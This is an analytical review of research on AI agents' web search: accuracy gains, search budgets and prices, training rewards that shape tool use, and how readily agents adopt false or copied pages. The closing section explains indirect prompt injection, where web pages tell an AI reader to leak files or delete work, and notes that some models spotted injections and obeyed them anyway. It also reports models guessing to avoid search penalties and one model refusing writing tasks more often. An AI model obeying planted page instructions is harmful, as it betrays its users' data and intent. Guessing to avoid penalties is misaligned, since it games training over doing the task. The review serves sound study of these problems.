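Kale's tests, run in August 2026, show that agents should not limit their searches to things that happened after the model's training. The tests include 783 questions about dated facts from before the models' training ended, such as who held a post in a given year. In principle, the models could have answered all of them from memory.

Search improved accuracy even on old, public facts, which models may not have learned reliably. With up to two searches per question, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 90.7% for GPT-5, from 73.1% to 86.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 52.3% to 84.6% for the smaller GPT-5-mini.

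For GPT-5, the improvement amounts to about 119 more correct answers. If it had made the maximum of two searches on every question, the fees would have been $15.66 at OpenAI's price of $10 per 1,000 searches, or about 13 cents per additional correct answer. At $0.25 per 1,000, that would fall to about a third of a cent. Reading the results costs extra, but plenty of users would pay that for a correct answer. GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing in the other study, and differences in the questions and the search tool probably explain much of the contrast. OpenAI's built-in search can draw on far more than five snippets.

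Accuracy in these tests was lower on questions where the model searched more. GPT-5-mini was right on 94% of the older facts when it didn't search, 86% when it searched once and 65% when it searched twice. A model is more likely to search twice when the question is hard or the first search has failed, and it would probably get those questions wrong anyway, so the lower accuracy doesn't mean that the second search did harm.

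Better searches may matter more than extra ones. Kale also asked four models 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' training. The models got between 61% and 71% right with their built-in search, and between 85% and 91% with a separate system that fetched information through Google. Their failures with built-in search came mainly from badly written queries and poor choices of source. An observer could easily mistake this problem for too much searching.

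We can learn little about long research tasks from questions that one or two searches can settle. In Xie and colleagues' curve, accuracy on answerable questions kept rising until the search limit reached about seven, but losses on unanswerable questions cancelled the gain. Of the three OpenAI models they compared, a version of o4-mini built for long research projects was the most accurate on answerable questions, but it cost about 38,900 units per correct response, more than 220 times as much as GPT-4o-mini without search. That cost isn't justified for looking up the number of cubs in a tiger's litter, but it might be for a question that would take a person all day to answer.

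*Can Agents Price a Reaction?* (2026) tests agents on tasks that do need many steps. Agents had up to 40 steps to estimate the cost of the ingredients for a chemical reaction. They had to identify each chemical, look up suppliers' prices, choose packs of the right size and work out the cost per gram of product. They looked up prices in a fixed database of 230,775 quotes, so this is only an analogy for web search. The best agent came within 25% of the right cost on about half of the reactions.

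Models that made more tool calls did much better. The correlation between a model's average number of calls and its accuracy was 0.98. Some models hardly used their tools and got almost everything wrong, which inflates that figure, but the correlation was still about 0.77 without them.

Within most of the leading models, however, failed attempts used more calls than successful ones: 7% more for Kimi K2.5, 36% more for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 38% more for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 52% more for Qwen3.5-Plus. The extra calls were mostly further requests for suppliers' prices by agents that already had quotes but couldn't decide on a pack. GPT-5 was the exception. Its failed attempts used about 14% fewer calls, which suggests that it gave up too soon or guessed.

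The extra calls did not necessarily cause the failures, since a reaction with obscure ingredients can lead to both more lookups and a wrong answer. A long search is productive rather than stuck if each call brings the agent closer to an answer, which the number of calls doesn't measure.

### Is "compulsive" the right word?

Llama 3.2 comes close to searching whether or not it helps. In tests by Wu, Lee and colleagues, it searched on all 500 names, though only 57% of the searches would have improved its answer. The researchers also gave it a free calculator for word problems with large numbers. It used the calculator on 97% of them, and its accuracy fell from 18% to 2% because it often failed to use the tool properly.

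Other models in the same tests searched too little. Mistral Small 3.1 didn't search on any of the 500 names, although forced searches raised its score from 0.70 to 0.83. GPT-OSS-120B searched on 30% of the names when the ideal was 61%. A developer who cut these models' search allowance would be addressing the wrong problem.

Most agents aim their searches badly, so the same model runs some searches it doesn't need and skips others it does need. "Compulsive" is therefore a bad description of agents in general. It fits better when an agent is stuck, either because the question has no answer or because the agent can't use what it has already found. On easy questions, the excess is a fraction of a search on average, but a stuck agent may keep searching until it reaches its limit, and each search adds to what it has to read.

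## Does price decide how often agents search?

A stuck agent might stop searching sooner if it knew that each search cost money, but it usually isn't told the price. Two teams have put prices in the prompt to see whether agents respond to them. Others have changed the scoring in training so that each search lowers the model's score, even if the model never sees a price.

### A price tag in the prompt

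Wu, Lee and colleagues added prices to their test of 500 names. The prompt gave the cost of a search, a total budget of $10,000, and the number of names and searches the model had completed. The cost ranged from nothing to $10,000. One version of the prompt also gave the number of searches the model could still afford, while the other left the model to work this out. For example, if searches cost $50 and the model has made 120, it has spent $6,000 and can afford 80 more.

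The reported results cover six open-weight models: GPT-OSS-120B, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, Google's Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 3.2. They do not include GPT-5.5, the only closed frontier model in the wider study.

When the prompt gave the number of searches left, most models searched less as the price rose, but they still overspent. The reasoning version of Qwen3 stayed closest to its budget, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. The price barely affected how much Llama and Mistral searched. Gemma and the other version of Qwen3 often overspent even above $50 a search, where the budget covers fewer than 200 of the 500 names. When the models had to do the arithmetic themselves, all six went over budget.

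In this test, the software kept running searches after the money had run out, so only the prompt could discourage overspending. The prompt may also not have been very convincing, because it priced a single web search at $10,000.

The models also used their search budgets on the wrong names. Wu, Lee and colleagues ranked the names by how much a search improved each answer and found that the models' choices matched this ranking poorly. That comparison is harsh because the names arrived one at a time. A model on its fortieth name can't know whether the remaining 460 would benefit more, so even a model that judged each name perfectly would fall short of a ranking made in hindsight. Mentioning the cost didn't seem to help, as most models gained slightly more from searching when the prompt left it out.

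These prices are far above anything a search service charges. The budget covers a search for every name unless the price exceeds $20 per search. At Google's fee of 1.4 cents, the highest on the price lists, it would buy more than 700,000 searches. The test is useful for seeing whether agents economise when search is expensive, but a cut from $10 to $0.25 per 1,000 searches falls entirely within the range where the agent can afford to search every time.

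### Bigger budgets at the same prices

In EcoAgent-Bench, Wu, Gong and colleagues kept the prices fixed and changed the budget. GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Claude Sonnet called the priced tools directly, with up to ten turns per task.

An agent with five times the budget can afford the same things as one whose prices are all divided by five. The results therefore give some idea of what happens when all tools become cheaper. They are less informative about what happens when search becomes cheaper but reading does not.

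The first experiment used 115 tasks that an agent could answer only through deep research, at a total cost of about 322 units. GPT-5.4 attempted them with budgets of 202, 370 and 644 units, of which only the last two could cover the research. It used deep research on none of the tasks at the smallest budget, one at the middle budget and three at the largest. It called no tools in 64% to 79% of its attempts, so a lack of budget was clearly not the main obstacle.

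The second experiment used 72 tasks that an agent could solve with a cheap search and a quick read. The table gives each model's average spending per task.

| Model | Budget of 90 | Budget of 240 | Budget of 480 | Tasks with deep research at 480 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | 62 | 90 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 122 | 161 | 191 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 | 191 | 248 | 14 |

All three models spent more on the same tasks as their budgets grew. This is the best evidence from either team that agents use more tools when they can afford more. At the largest budget, Gemini bought deep research on 14 tasks that didn't need it, compared with one at each smaller budget. But spending rose much less than the budgets did. The spending figures also include reading documents and using other tools, so they can't be converted into numbers of searches. At the smallest budget, Sonnet and Gemini spent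 more than their limit on average, so they hardly treated it as binding.

GPT-5.4's low spending in this table came largely from giving up or guessing. It spent an average of 97 units per task across all 304 tasks, against 207 for Sonnet and 268 for Gemini. It completed only 3.9% of the tasks correctly and within budget, compared with 24.0% for Sonnet and 17.4% for Gemini. GPT-5.4 therefore spent roughly 2,500 units per success, while Sonnet spent 860 and Gemini 1,540.

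Four coding agents, including Claude Code with Opus 4.8, completed far more of the tasks. But they worked from a different price list, and Wu, Gong and colleagues estimated their costs afterwards from running time and file changes, so the agents' success isn't evidence that they paid attention to prices. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced the three models in the table, and newer models may handle budgets better.

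### How free searches become a habit

Training can make a model search a lot without anyone intending it. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, a program scores several attempts at each question. It then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Training makes attempts that scored above average more likely and those that scored below average less likely.

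Suppose the program gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and the model makes four attempts:

| Searches | Answer | Score | Result after comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Right | 1 | +0.58 |
| One | Right | 1 | +0.58 |
| Six | Right | 1 | +0.58 |
| None | Wrong | 0 | −1.73 |

Training reinforces the attempt with six searches exactly as much as the successful one with none. The only failure came from an attempt without a search, so on balance training pushes the model towards searching. If all four attempts had been right, every score would have equalled the average and training would have changed nothing, however many searches the model had made. Training therefore pushes the model to search on questions where searching helps but doesn't push it to stop on easy ones, so if it can't tell the two kinds apart, it will search on both.

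In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent from scratch and rewarded it only for its answers. By the fiftieth training step, it searched in almost every attempt. The share of its searches that came after it already had enough evidence rose to about half. Yet the share of questions it could answer without searching also rose, from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in models that used tools for mathematics. Tool calls increased during training when the score rewarded only correct answers. Rewarding fewer calls as well cut them by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter model, with no loss of accuracy in either. This supports the explanation, but needless calls are easier to identify in mathematics than in web search, because calculations don't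 go out of date as facts can.

Training of this kind can't be the only cause. In early 2025, *SMART* found plenty of needless tool use in ordinary chat models that could either work out a school maths problem themselves or call a tool. It measured overuse as the share of all questions that a model could solve unaided but used a tool on anyway. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the rate was above 50%.

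The remedy in *SMART* did not involve price. The researchers trained models on worked examples that explained at each step why the model's own knowledge was enough or why it needed a tool. Tool use fell by 24% and performance improved.

Zeng and colleagues also found large differences between groups of models on easy maths problems. Open models without special tool training averaged 0.86 tool calls per problem, while those trained with rewards for correct answers averaged 1.42. Commercial and other models that the team accessed through an online service averaged 0.53, with GPT-5.2 at 0.10. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training because the groups contain different models, but it does show that a capable model doesn't have to use tools heavily.

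### Charging for searches in training

Tang and colleagues tried to reduce searching by subtracting a fixed number of points for each search during training. The number of searches fell sharply, but so did accuracy, and training collapsed at around step 250. The team thinks the model avoided the penalty by guessing. The experiment shows that a penalty in training can change behaviour far more than a price in a prompt, though not necessarily for the better.

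Their alternative charges only for searches that appear unnecessary. The model attempts each question several times with search and several times without. The penalty then depends on the results:

- If enough attempts succeed without search, every search costs points.
- If attempts succeed only with search, the model pays for searches beyond the smallest number that led to a right answer.
- If the results are unclear, searching is free.

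The penalties apply only to fully correct answers, so a wrong guess scores no better for using fewer searches. They begin only after accuracy has stopped improving, so that the model has time to learn how to search.

On seven sets of questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 0.97 searches per question and 48.7% accuracy. The most accurate competing method reached 49.8% but used 2.19 searches. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the new method was the most accurate, at 45.8% with 1.13 searches. Agents can therefore learn to search much less with little or no loss of accuracy, but this required a penalty that varied with the agent's need to search. Search fees don't vary this way, because a service charges the same for a useless search as for a useful one.

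A developer could use the real fee as the penalty for searching. If a right answer is worth $1 and search costs $10 per 1,000 calls, an attempt scores 1 for a right answer, minus 0.01 for each search. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, one without searching and one with a single search, and the other two fail without searching. After the four scores are compared with each other, they become +1.01, +0.99, −1 and −1, so the search makes almost no difference.

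Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, give the general version of this argument. If α is the weight on economy, the result for an attempt is

(accuracy score − group average) / σ + a term that shrinks with α

where σ is the standard deviation of the accuracy scores. As α gets smaller, the effect of economy disappears. A large α causes the opposite problem, because the model starts skipping tools it needs.

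The argument works only if some attempts fail. When all of them succeed, the accuracy scores are identical and σ is zero, so the attempts differ only in their searches. Four right answers, two with one search and two with none, would score 0.99, 0.99, 1 and 1. After comparison, these become −1, −1, +1 and +1. Even a tiny penalty then strongly discourages searching on easy questions, where a search is most likely to be unnecessary. Yan and colleagues kept only questions with a mixture of successes and failures for this stage of training, which excluded many of the easiest.

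If a developer using this kind of training put the true search fee into the score, lowering the fee from $10 to $0.25 per 1,000 searches would probably change the agent very little. If some attempts fail, even the higher fee, one cent per search, is too small a penalty to have much effect. If all succeed, dividing by the standard deviation largely cancels out the size of the penalty.

### What the Metis figures measure

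Yan and colleagues avoided having to choose α by scoring accuracy and economy separately. A right answer earns 1/(*T* + 1) points for economy, where *T* is the number of tool calls, so it earns one point with no calls, half a point with one and a third with two. A wrong answer earns no economy points, and training compares a right answer's economy score only with those of other right answers. The team used this method to train Metis, an Alibaba agent that answers questions about images and can run code and search for text or matching pictures.

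The paper's best-known result compares two ways of training. Tool use was 98% with training that rewarded accuracy alone and 2% with the other method. The abstract applies these figures to all tool calls, while the introduction applies them only to redundant ones. Both present the figures as an example without naming the test they came from, and the results tables give accuracy but not rates of tool use.

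The figures also don't measure web searching. Metis's tests involved images, documents and mathematics, and many of the calls it avoided would probably have run code to crop or enlarge a picture. About 36% of its reinforcement learning questions were search-oriented, but the paper gives no separate result for them.

The accuracy results are better documented. On all five tests in the comparison, giving economy a weight of 0.15 raised accuracy by 1.1 to 3.1 percentage points over no weight. Raising the weight to 0.20 lost some or all of the gain. Metis therefore supports the idea that rewarding economy in training can remove useless calls without making answers worse, but the drop from 98% to 2% is a poor estimate of how many web searches this would prevent.

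Metis also had instructions not to call tools "to confirm what you already know", which would have ruled out Willison's Cambridge search. An economy score counts that search as waste unless the developer also gives points for sources.

Some developers want their agents to search more. *LexiHorizon* (2026) describes training that gives an agent a bonus that grows with each tool call, up to 30 calls. The agent gets the bonus only if its answer earns some credit, so it can't collect points through useless calls alone. The reasoning is that an agent may have to phrase a query several ways before it finds the right page. This training rewards the agent for searching even if the developer has to pay for every call.

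### From the developer's bill to the agent

The fee itself reaches an agent only through the caps, default settings and instructions that the developer chooses.

Tests with o4-mini by Xie and colleagues showed that caps stop agents that would otherwise keep searching. The agent doesn't have to know about the cap. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), the training prompt told the agent it could search as many times as it wanted, but the software cut it off after four turns. The claim that developers keep default settings strict because of price comes mainly from Ceramic.

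Amani and colleagues tested how instructions affect how often three OpenAI models search the web. They took the passages about web search from published copies of the models' standing instructions, put them into a common format and gave each model the passages written for the others. Each combination of model and passages then answered the same 1,000 user messages. The table shows how many messages led to a search.

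| Model | GPT-5.3-chat's instructions | GPT-4.1-mini's instructions | o4-mini's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 145 | 169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, o4-mini searched on 478 messages instead of 634, about a quarter fewer. Those instructions list more situations that call for a search than the others, but are also more precise, which may be why o4-mini searched less. With o4-mini's instructions, GPT-5.3-chat's total rose only from 140 to 169.

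Swapping the two models' instructions left most of the difference in how often they searched. With their own instructions, o4-mini searched on 494 more messages than GPT-5.3-chat. Giving o4-mini the other model's instructions closed 32% of that gap, and giving GPT-5.3-chat o4-mini's instructions closed 6%. The rest must come from the models themselves or from parts of the set-up that the swap left unchanged. A developer who wants fewer searches may reduce them more by choosing another model than by rewriting the prompt.

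### What a lower fee probably changes

None of the studies reviewed here varied the real search fee. The prices in the prompts were invented, the penalties in training were points rather than money, and Amani and colleagues changed instructions without changing what anyone paid. The effect of near-free search therefore has to be inferred from the ways a fee can influence an agent.

A price cut doesn't change the agent's model or prompt, so any immediate change in how often it searches must come from spending limits. Under a limit of $1 a day, cutting the price from $10 to $0.25 per 1,000 searches raises the number of searches the agent can run from 100 to 4,000.

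Developers may later raise their caps or relax their instructions. A higher cap affects only the runs that would have reached the old one, mostly long research tasks and agents that are stuck. Strict instructions also save less money as the price of search falls. If each message needs one search, the 156 searches that o4-mini avoided would have cost $1.56 at $10 per 1,000, but only 4 cents at $0.25. The main financial reason to keep the instructions strict is then the cost of reading the results.

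Cheap search could have a larger effect through training. Metis's reinforcement learning used about 5,000 questions, with 16 attempts at each. If every attempt included one web search, a single pass through the questions would require 80,000 searches, costing $800 at $10 per 1,000 searches or $20 at $0.25. Lower fees make it easier to train agents on the live web, and agents rewarded only for right answers may learn to search by habit. But developers can already train agents on a stored collection of documents without paying search fees. Tang and colleagues' agent was trained on such a collection and learned to search almost every time.

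Ceramic, which sells search, should be able to test the effect of price using its own records. Its listed fee rose fivefold between August and November 2026, so it could check whether existing customers' agents searched less afterwards. A sharp drop would support Ceramic's view that price limits how often agents search, even at a small fraction of a cent. If usage barely changed, fees this low probably no longer affect how developers set up their agents.

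## Do agents trust what they read over what they know?

Search results enter an agent's context alongside the question, and the model has to decide how much weight to give them. Even if the search was sensible, the model can go wrong in two ways. It may adopt a page's false claim when it would have answered correctly without searching, or it may accept a sentence that looks like an answer without checking whether it is one. Searching for something the model could already answer correctly is a separate fault, which wastes money but does no other harm if the model ignores bad results.

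### A search that changed the subject

After a forced search, GPT-OSS-120B's "Sky Blue" answer switched from the colour to football, and its factuality score fell from 1 to 0.58. The full exchange, which Wu, Lee and colleagues published, suggests that the model did not switch because a page contradicted what it knew. The search returned three results about Coventry City and one about a women's football club in New Jersey, none of which contradicted the model's description of the colour.

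The harness required the model to answer from the search results, so the model wrote about the two clubs. At least two of its mistakes weren't in the results. It dated Coventry's entry to the Football League to 1898 instead of 1919 and swapped the old and new names of the stadium. The model had switched from a subject it knew well to one it knew less well, and it used its memory to fill the gaps between four short snippets.

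A Coventry supporter might have preferred the second answer, but the factuality score doesn't reflect that. The case is therefore weak evidence that models trust pages over their own knowledge. It does show that a model may use search results without first checking whether they are about the right thing.

Forced searches made 32% of this model's good answers less accurate. Among answers with top marks before the search, 11.4% became less complete and 8.5% less relevant. An answer with top marks can't improve its score, so some of these losses would probably occur even if the model wrote a new answer without searching.

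### When a page contradicts the model

Early tests suggested that models relied too much on memory. In 2021, researchers changed a name in a passage and found that models tended to give the answer they remembered. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports that a 2024 study traced this to clumsy editing and found that models readily followed false text when it was coherent and convincing.

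Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested this on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They started with 150 exam questions in psychology, economics and health, and kept the 86 that each of the five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Another model then turned the most believable wrong answer to each question into a document, such as an encyclopedia article, and the five models answered again with that document in their context.

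In most cases the models gave the document's wrong answer to a question they could have answered correctly without it. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 kept the right answer most often. Only about a third of responses mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model knew. Gemini and the two open-weight models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the answer, so a user who saw only the answer would have missed it.

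Luo and colleagues also gave the models realistic writing tasks based on the false documents. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. Users need more help with subtle falsehoods, because they can spot absurd claims themselves.

These results may overstate how much agents defer to pages they find themselves, because the researchers put each document straight into the prompt. Someone who gives a model a document often wants an answer based on it.

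*The Web Tool Trap* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2026) presents BrowseBench, a browsing test with 1,500 questions, 300 in each of five fields: culture and society, science and technology, biology and medicine, environment, and finance. It separately measures how much a model relies on calling search and how much it relies on the results. The unnecessary search rate counts searches made when the model's own knowledge was enough. The false information rate is the share of retrieved false items that the model adopted.

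Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on both measures, with 24.8% unnecessary searches and 28.0% of false items adopted. Llama 3.1 70B did worst, with 52.9% and 67.7%, and GPT-4o was in between, with 32.5% and 37.9%. The ten models rank in almost the same order on both measures. The two faults could have a common cause, or weaker models may just do worse at most things.

BrowseBench is hard to interpret further because Guo and colleagues published it as a three-page abstract that doesn't explain how the false content reached the models. The abstract also doesn't report whether the model knew the truth in each case where it adopted a falsehood, so the 28% may include claims the model knew nothing about. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

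Other tests show models resisting false pages. *DeepStress* (2026) made every relevant document false, and agents still answered many questions correctly in a set called HotpotQA, probably from memory, since no document contained the right answers. They had much less knowledge to draw on for a set of more obscure questions. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt a false answer more often when they already find it plausible.

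Agents can also trust their memory too much. *FrontierFinance* (2026) tracked the pages that agents tried to open during financial research. For Claude Fable 5, 26.7% of these pages were on sites that hadn't appeared in its earlier searches, so the model had supplied the addresses itself. These addresses failed more often than ones from search results, either because the model had made them up or because the sites blocked automated visitors.

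### What pages do to a question with no answer

Search makes models somewhat less likely to abstain on unanswerable questions, and two examples from Xie and colleagues show how this happens. When Kimi K2 was asked for the latest coordinates of Atlantis, it explained before searching that nobody had ever confirmed a location, but after one search it gave the coordinates of a rock formation in Mauritania. When GPT-4o-mini was asked to name two dragons that a cotton rat can eat, it said before searching that dragons are mythical, but after one search it named two lizards that eat rodents.

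To see how much the retrieved text mattered, the team had a model label each document by whether it gave a reason not to answer. They then grouped the unanswerable questions by the mix of documents the search returned. The table shows the range across six models.

| Retrieved documents that gave a reason not to answer | Correct abstention |
|---|---|
| None | 16–20% |
| Some, but no more than half | 36–57% |
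| More than half, but not all | 72–84% |
| All | 89–99% |

Xie and colleagues describe the documents in the top row as supporting an answer. But the labelling model judged only whether a document gave a reason to abstain, so that row may include many irrelevant pages. The pattern also doesn't prove that the documents caused the abstentions, because if many writers have already debunked a question, the model can probably recognise it as flawed without the documents.

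The team tried to test the cause by adding ten documents per question to the collection that explained why the information was unavailable. Average abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. The team suspects the new documents ranked too low in the results or were outnumbered by others. If so, the experiment did little to change what the models read.

Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions contained a reason not to answer. This is unsurprising because people mostly write about what they know or believe. People who have a theory about where Atlantis was publish coordinates, and few others have much reason to write about its location. Nobody needs a page explaining that tigers don't lay eggs, and there are endless other false assumptions that such pages would have to cover. When a question is too vague, a search can't find the missing detail because only the user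 knows it. Search engines add to the problem by returning pages that match the query, so a search for the coordinates of Atlantis finds pages that list them.

### A sentence in place of an investigation

In the cases so far, the model usually knew the answer or knew that there wasn't one. *DRNOISE* (2026) covers research questions that an agent can't answer from memory. One question is which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document gives the answer, so the agent has to find the certificates and delivery records and compare them. Two separate sets of records lead to the same answer, Brindle Components.

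The researchers then added one false document to the searchable collection and left all the true records in place. For the supplier question, this document was a short trade review naming a different company, Orison Fabrication. The table shows the effect on 100 such tasks, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Correct without the false page | Correct with it | Previously correct answers that switched to the false one |
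|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

GPT-5.4 also searched less when the false page was present, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. It retrieved at least one true record on every task, but it found a complete set on only 16 tasks, down from 45. When the researchers gave it all the records directly, it solved all 100 tasks, and 91 even with the false page included, so it could do the reasoning when it had the records it needed.

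A short calculation in *DRNOISE* shows how a capable agent can fail this way. Suppose that exposing a false claim takes *m* more searches, and that before each one the agent has a probability *s* of stopping and accepting the claim. It then gives the false answer with probability

1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*m*</sup>

If *s* is 20% and four searches are needed, the agent gives the false answer 59% of the time. The same agent could be right every time when no false page leads it to stop. A larger search budget wouldn't help, because the agent stops before using up the one it has.

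Instructions made a large difference. In the run used for follow-up tests, GPT-5.4 solved 12 tasks with the false page present. A general instruction to verify its evidence raised that to 28, and an instruction to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 67. The second instruction was written for this trap, so it may help less against others.

The test is also harsher than much of the web, because the false answer always appears in plain words and the true one never does. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report stating the right answer, GPT-5.4 solved 63 tasks instead of 12. The large drops in the table therefore apply best to questions whose correct answer nobody has published, which is often why someone commissions research. Agents should be less likely to be misled when they look up well-known facts.

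Reading more pages doesn't always help either. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested agents on invented websites, with a false article placed at the top of the search results. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still repeated the false article's figure. Every model in *LiveNewsBench* (2026) ran more searches than it opened pages, which suggests that agents often take answers from the short extracts in the results without opening the pages.

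### When the page should win

Most of these experiments use pages that are wrong. An agent could get a perfect score on Luo and colleagues' multiple-choice questions by ignoring every document. The same agent would fail on Kale's 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained, because it could answer them correctly only by trusting an up-to-date page. The low scores on false pages are therefore not a reason to make models distrust search results in general.

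Models can also handle correct updates badly. *BlindToChange* (2026) describes a test called TRACK, in which a model could do worse with the right new fact than without it. The drop in performance grew as more of the facts in a chain of reasoning conflicted with the model's memory. In another test the paper describes, models considered whether a fact might have changed, mainly for facts that had, but this rarely affected their final answers.

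*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) argues against any fixed rule about which source to believe. Models' own knowledge is reliable on popular subjects and weak on obscure ones. Web pages can be wrong about both, and the paper mentions answers that faithfully repeated a forum joke and a satirical article. It also cites a finding that 57% of web queries return paragraphs that contradict each other.

An agent with good judgment would first consider how likely its own answer is to be right and whether the answer could have changed. Claude Shannon's birth date can't change, so if a single page gives a different date, the agent should check another source. But a company can replace its head overnight, so a recent announcement from the company should outweigh the model's memory. If the point matters, the agent should look for the original record before looking for another summary.

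An agent should also tell the user when a document conflicts with what it knows. Luo and colleagues want an answer to make clear what came from the document and what came from the model, and to let the reader verify the claim. In their writing tasks, GPT-5.4 came closest to this. It usually did the work, and it corrected the false claim more often than the other models did. Sonnet 5 was more likely to refuse.

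### Three reports or one report three times

Supporters of free searching can reply that an agent should read more sources. Other pages will expose the false one if the sources make their mistakes independently.

Suppose an agent is 90% sure of its answer, which is odds of 9 to 1, and then finds a news report that contradicts the answer. Assume such a report is four times as likely to appear if its claim is true as if it is false. The odds fall to 9 to 4, so the agent should now be 69% sure of its original answer. Two more independent reports would bring the odds to 9 to 64, or 12%, and the agent should change its mind. But if the other two are reprints of the first, the agent should still be 69% sure. An agent that counts reprints as separate evidence would drop an answer that is probably correct because of a single report.

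News articles are often reprinted. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher because the sample left out most of the collection it was drawn from, including many copies of the sampled articles. Most of the matches they examined came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndication.

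The team then showed four models 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each was true. The table gives the share each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with a note that they are one story | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
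| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The models had no prior information about these people, so accepting a report isn't a mistake in itself. The more important result is how much extra copies changed their answers. Both small models treated copies as confirmation, and the note had little effect on them. The increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance, and that model accepted none of the claims when the note was included. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* also found that most models give less weight to exact repeats.

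Reworded copies are harder to detect than exact ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim when the three reports used different words, although rewording a story doesn't make it independent. Software that looks for similar text also struggles. When Metales and colleagues had three language models rewrite 200 articles each, their copy detector linked none of the rewrites to the originals. As more publishers use AI to rewrite agency stories, agents will find it harder to tell whether three reports come from one source. Even agents that can tell may not act on it, since *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites work in which models could recognise that reports shared an origin but didn't use that information.

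Copies also made the models more likely to accept claims that contradicted known facts. With three copies, phi4's acceptance of lies about known facts rose from 7% to 24%, and its acceptance of legitimate updates to them rose from 5% to 20%. The copies did not make phi4 better at distinguishing legitimate updates from lies.

More sources help when they are different enough. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) summarises research in which duplicates and paraphrases barely improved the accuracy of answers, while a varied set of documents improved it a lot. One setting in *DeepStress* was built around this idea. Each search result had an even chance of being true or false, but the false claims disagreed with one another, so an agent that searched several times could in principle notice that only the true answer kept coming up. An agent can't detect a false story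 that spreads by copying this way, because the story looks as consistent as the truth.

### Does the price of search affect deference?

None of these studies both varied the price of search and measured how readily models followed what they read. Wu, Lee and colleagues varied the price and recorded how often models searched and how much they gained, but not whether the models gave up correct beliefs. BrowseBench measured needless searching and the adoption of false content in the same models, but didn't involve prices.

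Cheaper search could cause more errors by leading models to search more often, though there is little reason to expect it to make them more trusting, since the price doesn't change what a page contains. Suppose a model can answer 1,000 questions from memory, 1% of searches return a convincing false page, and the model adopts 28% of such claims, the lowest rate in BrowseBench. Searching on 250 of the questions would make 0.7 answers wrong on average, and searching on all of them would make 2.8 wrong. Search could easily add more correct answers than that on questions the model can't answer from memory.

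Cheap search also can't be relied on to correct the errors, because agents may stop searching early. In *DRNOISE*, agents had up to 100 steps for each task, but GPT-5.4 stopped after an average of 4.5 searches when the collection contained a false page.

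## Does reading more pages bring more attacks?

The document in *DRNOISE* misled agents with a false claim. A web page can also contain instructions addressed to any AI that reads it. An agent that obeys them might recommend the wrong hotel, send a private file to a stranger or delete its user's work, depending on what its tools allow. Agents that search more read more pages, so near-free search could lead to more successful attacks even if malicious pages become no more common.

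### Why a model can obey a web page

*Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake et al., 2023) first described this attack, known as indirect prompt injection. It is called "indirect" to distinguish it from attacks in which the user types the malicious instruction.

As David C explained, a model reads the user's request and the page as one sequence of text. The harness can label the page as outside material, but the label is also text, and the model has learned only from examples how much weight to give it. This training can fail on a page unlike any of those examples.

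Models can't ignore every instruction on a page, because users often want them to follow some. For example, a user might ask an agent to install a program by following the developer's guide. The model has to judge which instructions serve the user's request, and an attacker can write instructions that seem to serve it.

Recognising an attack doesn't always stop a model from following it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models pages with real injections from the web. In six cases, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

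### A formula for exposure

Suppose a share *p* of pages is hostile and a share *s* of hostile pages succeeds against the agent. The chance that any one page leads to a successful attack is *ps*, so the chance that it doesn't is 1 − *ps*. If each page is independent of the others, an agent that reads *n* pages suffers at least one successful attack with probability

1 − (1 − *ps*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and *s* is 1%, a million runs of 20 pages each would include about 20 with a successful attack, and a million runs of 200 pages each would include about 200. When a run's risk is this small, it grows in proportion to the number of pages read.

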